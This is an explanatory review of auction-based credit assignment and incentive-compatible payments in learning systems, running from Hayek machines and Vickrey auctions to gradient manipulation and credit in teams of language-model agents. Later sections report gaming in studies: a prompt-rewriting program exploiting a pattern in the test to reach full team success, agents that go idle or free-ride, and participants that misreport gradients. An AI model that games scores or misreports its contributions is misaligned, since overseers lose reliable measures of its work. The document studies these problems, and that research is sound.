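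A bid also sets both a rule's priority and the price it pays to act. Suppose a programmer gives an emergency rule a bid of 80 so that it acts first, and the next rule bids 30. The emergency rule pays 80 and receives 30, so it loses 50 every time it acts unless it also earns a reward. Baum and Durdanovic say this is why many programs a person might write would not survive in such an economy. They also say that the first Hayek system could solve large puzzles only if it received rewards for partial progress. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) likewise reports efficient solutions to puzzles of any size with intermediate rewards and simple features.

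### Paying the second-highest bid

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) replaces Holland's payment rule with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The next table shows the profit of a component that values its turn at 0.8.

| Highest rival bid | Profit if it bids 0.5 | Profit if it bids 0.8 | Profit if it bids 1.0 |
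|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The component's bid determines whether it wins, but the price depends only on its rivals' bids. Bidding 0.8 is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do, because a lower bid can lose a profitable turn and a higher bid can win an unprofitable one. The price is a Groves payment because it equals the value the runner-up loses by not winning.

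To apply this to a sequence of actions, Chang and colleagues hold an auction at every step. If component $i$ wins at step $t$, its profit is

$$r_t + \gamma \max_k b^k_{t+1} - \max_{j \ne i} b^j_t .$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the highest bid at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The last is the price. If every component bids honestly at the next step, the highest bid there equals the most that the system can earn from that point. The component's revenue is then the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, which is the global value of letting it act. An honest bid equals that value, so the auction selects the best action.

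If the components knew these values from the start, honest bidding would be a dominant strategy. But a component's value normally depends on later bids, so Chang and colleagues can prove only that honest bidding is an equilibrium. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they prove a stronger result by working backwards. At the last step, a component's value depends only on the reward, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Given honest bidding at that step, the same reasoning applies to the step before it, and so on back to the start.

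### Why each component needs a clone

The Vickrey rule does not conserve money. Suppose C bids 100 and its highest rival bids 10. C pays 10, but B receives 100, so the system creates 90. C could also bid 1,000 and still pay 10. B would then treat unlocking the door as worth 1,000 and might outbid a component whose action would be more useful. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

To fix this, they give every component a clone that can perform the same action. If C and its clone both bid honestly, the two highest bids are both 100, so the winner pays 100 and B receives 100.

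Clones also provide competition. Suppose two components value their turns at 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0. The first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second would have to pay 100 to win a turn worth 2. Neither has a reason to change its bid, so the worse component acts every time. If the first component had a clone that also bid 100, the winner would lose 99 and the clones would learn to bid less.

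This remedy doesn't rule out every bad equilibrium. If C bids 1,000 and its clone bids 100, C still pays 100 and breaks even, while B receives 1,000. In the main experiments, the two clones used the same bidding network, so learning to overbid would raise both bids and make the winner lose money. Chang and colleagues report that overall performance differed little when they gave the clones separate networks.

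### What the auction experiments found

In the simplest experiment, four actions earned fixed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With clones and a Vickrey auction, the components learned to bid closest to these values and the system performed best. Without clones, the bids were more spread out because the winner had less reason to learn its exact value.

In a harder task with six positions in a row, the system started at the left end and earned 0.8 by reaching the right end within 20 steps. Chang and colleagues compared three payment rules that are equivalent in theory when clones bid the same amount. But each clone drew its bid at random from a shared distribution, so the highest and second-highest bids usually differed.

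| Payment rule | Previous winner receives | Current winner pays | Result with clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Credit reached earlier steps, but bids were less accurate |
| Vickrey | Highest bid | Second-highest bid | Bids were near the true values, but a bubble favoured moving left |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Bids were more accurate than under the bucket brigade, and learning was fastest |

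The rule that worked best, which was not the one in the theorem, conserved money and made the price independent of the winner's own bid. Without clones, bids under this rule fell almost to zero because each step passed back only the second-highest bid. None of the versions without clones found the best policy.

Chang and colleagues used the credit-conserving rule in two larger tests. In one, components bid to rotate or shift images of handwritten digits so that a fixed classifier could recognise them. The system averaged 0.933 out of 1. In the other, the system chose among three previously trained skills to open a door and reach a goal. When they moved the reward to a different goal, the auction system adapted faster than a single network choosing among the same skills. They suggest that separate bidding networks are easier to retrain because fewer weights have to change, but call the evidence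 only tentative. Both tests used only three runs.

In these experiments, only one component acts at a time, whereas many units in a neural network are active at once and one unit's output can serve several others. Ohsawa, Akuzawa and colleagues (2018) extend the idea to trade in representations in *Neuron as an Agent*, where each agent maximises its reward minus its costs. They report a theoretical result that the auction leads each agent to value others by counterfactual returns. These are a form of marginal contribution, so a buyer has to estimate them.

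### Fixed bids in Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revives the Hayek machine with language models. All agents in an experiment use the same model, which doesn't change during training. They differ in their written instructions, which tell each agent when to wake up and what to do. The highest bidder among the awake agents acts and pays its bid to the previous winner. The last agent to act receives the task's reward, and every agent pays a periodic rent.

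The winner pays its own bid, as in the Hayek machine. When a new agent first competes, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so that the agent is sure to get a turn, and then keeps that bid fixed. Because agents never choose their bids, the experiments don't test whether they would report their values honestly.

Qi and colleagues argue that selection can make prices accurate anyway. Suppose the best possible agent for a situation would earn 14 per turn, the highest bid is 10, and each newcomer bids 1 more than the highest bid so far. Capable newcomers can profit at bids of 11, 12 and 13, and break even at 14. A newcomer that bids 15 loses money and eventually goes bankrupt, so the highest surviving bid should end up between 13 and 14.

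Their theorem assumes that the same situation keeps recurring, that average payoffs don't change, and that the system keeps producing nearly optimal newcomers. The second assumption is hard to satisfy while the population is changing, because each agent's income includes the next winner's bid. An agent also makes the same bid in every situation. If its action is worth 20 on hard problems and 2 on easy ones, a bid of 11 is wrong for both. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that fixed bids are a coarse approximation. They say fixed bids worked better than bids written by the language model, equal bids and bids proportional to wealth, but they give no figures for this comparison.

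### Performance on mathematics and finance

In a test on competition mathematics, Qi and colleagues deliberately used a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and limited each agent to short answers and a single role, such as planning or checking. They report that training raised accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent without these limits. But in another table they label 57.0% as the best result and give a mean of 43.9%, which is below the single agent's score.

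It is unclear what this mean covers. For a separate science task, Qi and colleagues took the mean and best results over checkpoints saved during training. If they did the same for mathematics, the mean understates the final performance because it includes weak early populations, while the best result benefits from choosing the most favourable checkpoint. They also took the single agent's score from officially reported results instead of running the agent themselves. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the economy reliably beats one unrestricted agent.

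An experiment on a finance task removed parts of the system one at a time. "Exploration" here means replacing unsuccessful agents with corrected versions, and "exploitation" means making modified copies of wealthy agents.

| System | Mean accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Without auctions | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Without exploitation | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| Without exploration | 26.0 | 40.0 |
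| Single agent with all tools | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The test set had only 20 questions, so each was worth five percentage points. Removing auctions lowered the mean score by 4.5 points, less than one question, while removing exploration lowered it by 26.5 points, more than five questions. The system without auctions still had a higher mean score than the single agent.

Other results also suggest that rewriting the agents mattered. On a task to reduce the cost of moving data between cloud services, the evolving system reached an average cost of 673, while a group of agents that made repeated attempts without evolving reached 999 at best. In the science experiment, descendants of one agent took part in most of the successful attempts. Over several generations, their instructions gained checks such as counting equations and unknowns, and substituting an answer back into the original equations.

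### Gains from prices and gains from selection

The payments could still matter despite these results, because they determine which agents become wealthy enough to copy and which go bankrupt. A sharper test would keep the bankruptcies and rewrites but divide each reward equally among the agents that acted. If performance stayed the same, the payments would be adding little to selection.

Chang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for prices that encourage honest bidding. They kept the set of components fixed, so selection couldn't explain the differences between payment rules. On the six-position task, bids were more accurate and learning was faster under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule than under the bucket brigade. However, the task was small, there were only five runs, and the advantage depended on having clones of the components.

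The Hayek machine shows that bids can matter even without an incentive for honesty. Its performance dropped sharply in a lottery test that changed only how bids determined the winner. Removing auctions had a smaller effect in Economy of Minds, possibly because its bids contain less information. A Hayek agent simulated its actions on the current puzzle before bidding, so its bid could reflect how much progress it would make. In Economy of Minds, an agent's bid is the same for every problem, and its wake-up instructions determine whether it is suitable for the current one. During testing, Qi and colleagues switch off all payments, so the bids only rank the agents that are awake.

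## Can a neuron misreport?

In Economy of Minds, the system sets the bids, so no agent can lie about its value. It is also unclear whether a neuron can lie. Incentive compatibility protects a designer from participants who know something the designer doesn't and can choose what to report. A component that can't do this may not need the protection.

### What misreporting requires

Balduzzi's neuron lacks four traits of a forecaster who misreports. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 may report 0.8 to win approval. That forecaster has a belief that differs from the report, can choose among reports, can accept a worse score now for a later gain, and will still want that gain if the payment rule changes.

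In a footnote, Balduzzi rejects the phrase "truthful reporting" for neurons. He doesn't give a reason, but his model provides one. The synaptic weight is the neuron's only record of an input's expected utility, so the neuron can't hold one estimate and report another. The weight can still be wrong, like a thermometer that reads low. For example, its faithful value might be 1 when it has only reached 0.4.

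A neuron can't observe its receivers' utilities, so those utilities are private information in one sense. But the receivers can't withhold or distort them. The neuron lacks the information because no connection carries it, so the remedy is a better connection or a better estimate rather than a payment for disclosure.

The learning rule calculates a slope at the current weight and makes a small change, without choosing among reports. It has no term for later rewards, so it can't use the strategy of a market trader who moves the price the wrong way and then profits from correcting it. If the modeller replaces the utility function, the rule immediately starts optimizing the new score, and no part of the neuron is still optimizing the old one.

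Balduzzi can still call neurons rational agents because he defines a rational agent as one whose sole aim is to maximise the expected value of an objective function. That definition doesn't require beliefs or plans.

### Exploiting a score without intent

The analogy is still useful because a rule that increases a component's local score changes the component as if it wanted a higher score. The component can therefore exploit a badly designed score without any intent.

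If a designer uses the linear rule to train a component to forecast rain, and it rains on 70% of days, the expected score rises with the forecast, so training pushes the forecast to 1. The component has no belief to hide, but it ends up giving the same false forecast as a self-interested forecaster would.

Mechanism design is useful for choosing local scores because it matters, for any component that adjusts itself to raise its score, whether that score is proper and whether it leaves out an externality. But the component doesn't necessarily need a guarantee against every possible misreport.

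For example, suppose the designer uses the Brier rule but adds a bonus of 0.1 for any forecast of at least 0.95. A forecaster with a belief of 0.7 expects a score of −0.210 from reporting 0.7 and −0.173 from reporting 0.95, so the rule isn't incentive compatible. But a component that starts at 0.5 and follows the slope settles at 0.7. One that starts at 0.97 also moves down to 0.7, because the bonus doesn't affect the slope on either side of the jump at 0.95.

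The result depends on how the component searches. A REINFORCE unit that tries random forecasts could discover the bonus, as could a system that copies and mutates its most successful agents. If the component takes only small gradient steps, a designer has less reason to add safeguards against distant misreports, such as a VCG mechanism's extra optimisation runs.

### Participants who alter their gradients

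Firms or hospitals that train a model together without sharing their data can misreport. Each participant calculates a gradient from its own data and uses it to update the model. The participant knows the true gradient but can report a different one, can plan over many rounds, and keeps its own interests throughout training.

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study firms that benefit from having a good model and from their rivals having bad ones. In the simplest case, each firm sends an estimate of an average to a server, which returns the mean of the estimates. A firm can add random noise to its estimate and then subtract the effect of that noise from the mean it receives, so the noise harms only its rivals. Dorner and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium in which every firm's manipulation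 is finite.

Their remedy fines each firm $C$ times the squared distance between its message and the mean message, and divides the fine equally among the others. Suppose one of five firms adds noise with a variance of 25. Averaging the messages reduces this variance to 1, so each rival's expected squared error rises by 1, which is worth 1 to the firm. The firm's own fine rises by $16C$ on average. Its rivals' messages are also further from the mean on average, and the firm receives $C$ from their extra fines. The net cost is $15C$, so adding noise doesn't pay if $C$ is greater than 1/15.

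If the fine is large enough, honesty is an equilibrium and expected net payments are zero, but dishonest equilibria also exist. Like the payment to two weather observers for matching answers, the fine depends on whether reports agree rather than whether they are true.

Dorner and colleagues also propose a version without money, in which the server sends noisier answers to firms whose messages look suspicious. Their original theorem did not cover firms that ignore the server's answer. The noise doesn't hurt such a firm, so it can freely ruin its rivals' estimates. They found the gap while trying to formalise their results with a language model, and now assume that every firm gives the server's answer at least some weight.

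For training over many rounds, a large enough fine provably keeps each firm's best noise level below any chosen limit, whatever the others do. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex and that firms choose their noise levels in advance. In simulations with handwritten characters and tweets, adding almost no noise was the most profitable choice once the fine was large enough. On the character task, 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.006 on average. For comparison, a noise level of 9 raised the model's loss by 0.042.

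### Payments between neighbours

In *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, Chen and Wang (2026) remove the server and let agents exaggerate their gradients as well as add noise. Each agent averages its parameters with its neighbours' and then takes a step based on its own gradient.

Suppose five agents estimate a common average. Four agents' data average 0 and the fifth's average 10, so training with honest gradients approaches 2. If the fifth agent multiplies its gradients by 6, training approaches $60/10 = 6$ instead. Its own squared error falls from 64 to 16, but the average over all five agents rises from 16 to 32. The exaggerated gradient is the correct gradient of a cost function six times as large. Zhong and Angeli note that others can hardly detect an agent that follows the algorithm with a false cost function.

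In Chen and Wang's mechanism, each pair of neighbours compares how sharply their parameters changed course:

$$\Delta_i = \lVert \theta_{i,t+1} - 2\theta_{i,t} + \theta_{i,t-1} \rVert^2.$$

The agent with the larger value pays the other $C_t$ times the difference. If one agent's parameter goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.3, its value is 0.01. If its neighbour's parameter goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.7, that value is 0.09, so the neighbour pays $0.08C_t$. Both agents already have these numbers and can check the payment. Money moves only between agents, so the budget balances. Comparing changes in the steps rather than the steps themselves makes the payment more sensitive to manipulation relative to ordinary optimisation error.

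Chen and Wang call their guarantee $\epsilon$-incentive compatibility. If the other agents are honest, no pattern of manipulation can raise an agent's expected reward, after payments, by more than $\epsilon$ over all of training. This limit stays finite even if training never ends. Honesty is therefore an approximate equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy, a weaker guarantee that they attribute to the lack of a central coordinator. Making $\epsilon$ smaller requires a larger $C_t$, which increases the payments.

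Agents may still manipulate their gradients, but the amount of manipulation that can be profitable shrinks to zero over time. The shared model therefore approaches the exact optimum if the local losses are convex and the gradients and rewards meet standard smoothness conditions. For strongly convex losses, the bound on the squared error after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $T^{-v}$, where $v$ is between 1/2 and 2/3. At $v = 0.55$, ten times as many rounds reduce the bound by a factor of about 3.5.

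Chen and Wang tested the mechanism with five agents in a ring, two of which manipulated their gradients. The tasks were to classify handwritten characters and to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Without payments, the manipulators could increase their rewards by exaggerating their gradients or adding noise to them, but with large payments they earned the most by reporting honestly. The payments also reduced the damage to the model's accuracy when the manipulators used their most profitable settings.

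The theorem doesn't cover these experiments because it assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have. The printed payment coefficients also differ, growing over the first 1,000 rounds by a factor of about 1.7 in the character experiment and about 1,000 in the theorem. The experiments therefore support this kind of payment more than the theorem's specific guarantee.

The mechanism also doesn't cover saboteurs. Chen and Wang acknowledge that an agent with no interest in the model could collect payments by always using very small gradients.

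### Credit in teams of language models

A language-model agent can misreport in a way that a neuron can't, because it can receive information that its teammates lack and write something that contradicts that information. But the recent studies of credit in teams of such agents measure accuracy, effort or influence. None of the experiments below rewards an agent for a false report and checks whether it makes one.

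*Avalon-M1* (2026) and *s³* (2026) both give every agent the same credit for the team's result. *Avalon-M1* notes that methods with a shared reward have matched methods with individual credit on StarCraft benchmarks. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), objects that equal credit gives a decisive message the same weight as routine chatter.

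Training on a shared result can also leave one agent idle. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. They measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and recording how much the predicted probabilities of the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and it often left its messages blank or copied the planner.

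Zhang and colleagues trace this partly to a training formula that divides each turn's update by the number of turns. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation succeed equally, each turn in the shorter one gets three times the weight. Conversations with an idle agent tend to be shorter, so training reinforces them. Neither agent needs a motive to avoid work, since both share the same weights and reward.

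This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues say that the formula also favours short conversations when they fail, but dividing by fewer turns makes each turn's penalty larger. They found that removing the division reduced the problem without eliminating it. Their full method adds credit for each message's influence and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 58.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single trained agent. The credit for influence doesn't measure honesty, because a persuasive false message could also have a lot of influence.

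Other methods estimate individual contributions directly. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) rewards each agent for its marginal contribution, partly to discourage free-riding. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) tries an alternative message and runs the rest of the team to the end. In *COSAC* (2026), four small models answered ten science questions in turn. When the reward depended on a correct consensus, individual credit produced a final team reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for MA-GRPO. MA-GRPO did better under a different reward.

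*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) argues that Shapley values leave agents nothing to gain from free-riding, duplicating work or sabotage. For duplication, whether this holds depends on how the designer scores smaller groups of agents. Suppose agent B finds a fact worth 1 and agent A copies it. If the designer scores the reports already written, either report alone is worth 1, so A's Shapley value is 0.5. If the designer instead reruns the team without B, A has nothing to copy, so its Shapley value is 0.

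*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calculates Shapley values from the agents' finished claims, so if one agent copied another's finding, each would get half the credit. The paper compares this with rewarding each agent for its own success, which gives both agents full credit for the same finding. Agents trained on their own success improved when working alone, but groups of them did worse than the untrained group.

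He and colleagues also calculate when an agent should add a claim to the team's list. In the next table, the team has made eight claims, six of which are true, and there are ten true findings in all.

| Team score | Chance of being true above which a claim pays |
|---|---|
| Recall (share of true findings reported) | 0 |
| F1 (balances recall against false claims) | 0.33 |
| One point per true claim, minus three per false claim | 0.75 |

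Under recall, an agent should report any claim that has a chance of being true. Under F1, the threshold is half the team's current F1 score of 0.67. These thresholds show which claims each score encourages, but only if the agent already knows how likely its claim is to be true.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests Holmström's problem of private effort. Each of two agents must choose an option for its own case, and one option is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by making a query that incurs a penalty and forfeits a local reward of 0.35. In a version with a scripted partner, team success is worth 1 in total, so an agent gains from querying only if its share exceeds 0.35 plus the query penalty. With a penalty of 0.10, its share must exceed 0.45, although the query benefits the team at any share.

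GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to querying close to the predicted thresholds, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it understood the payoffs.

Malenfant then used a program that rewrites prompts to improve the game's overall score. For Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents that queried fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompt used the fact that the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. When Malenfant changed that pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and 0% in another. An alternative method, CREDIT, rewards a query for the improvement it causes, using pairs of cases that look the same but have different unsafe options. With CREDIT, agents kept relying on queries under all three patterns.

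This game comes close to testing honesty, because the experimenter knows what an agent has learned and can check its warning to the other agent. But a false warning earns the agent nothing, so the game only tests whether agents will give up reward to find the truth. It doesn't test whether they would still report the truth if lying earned them more.
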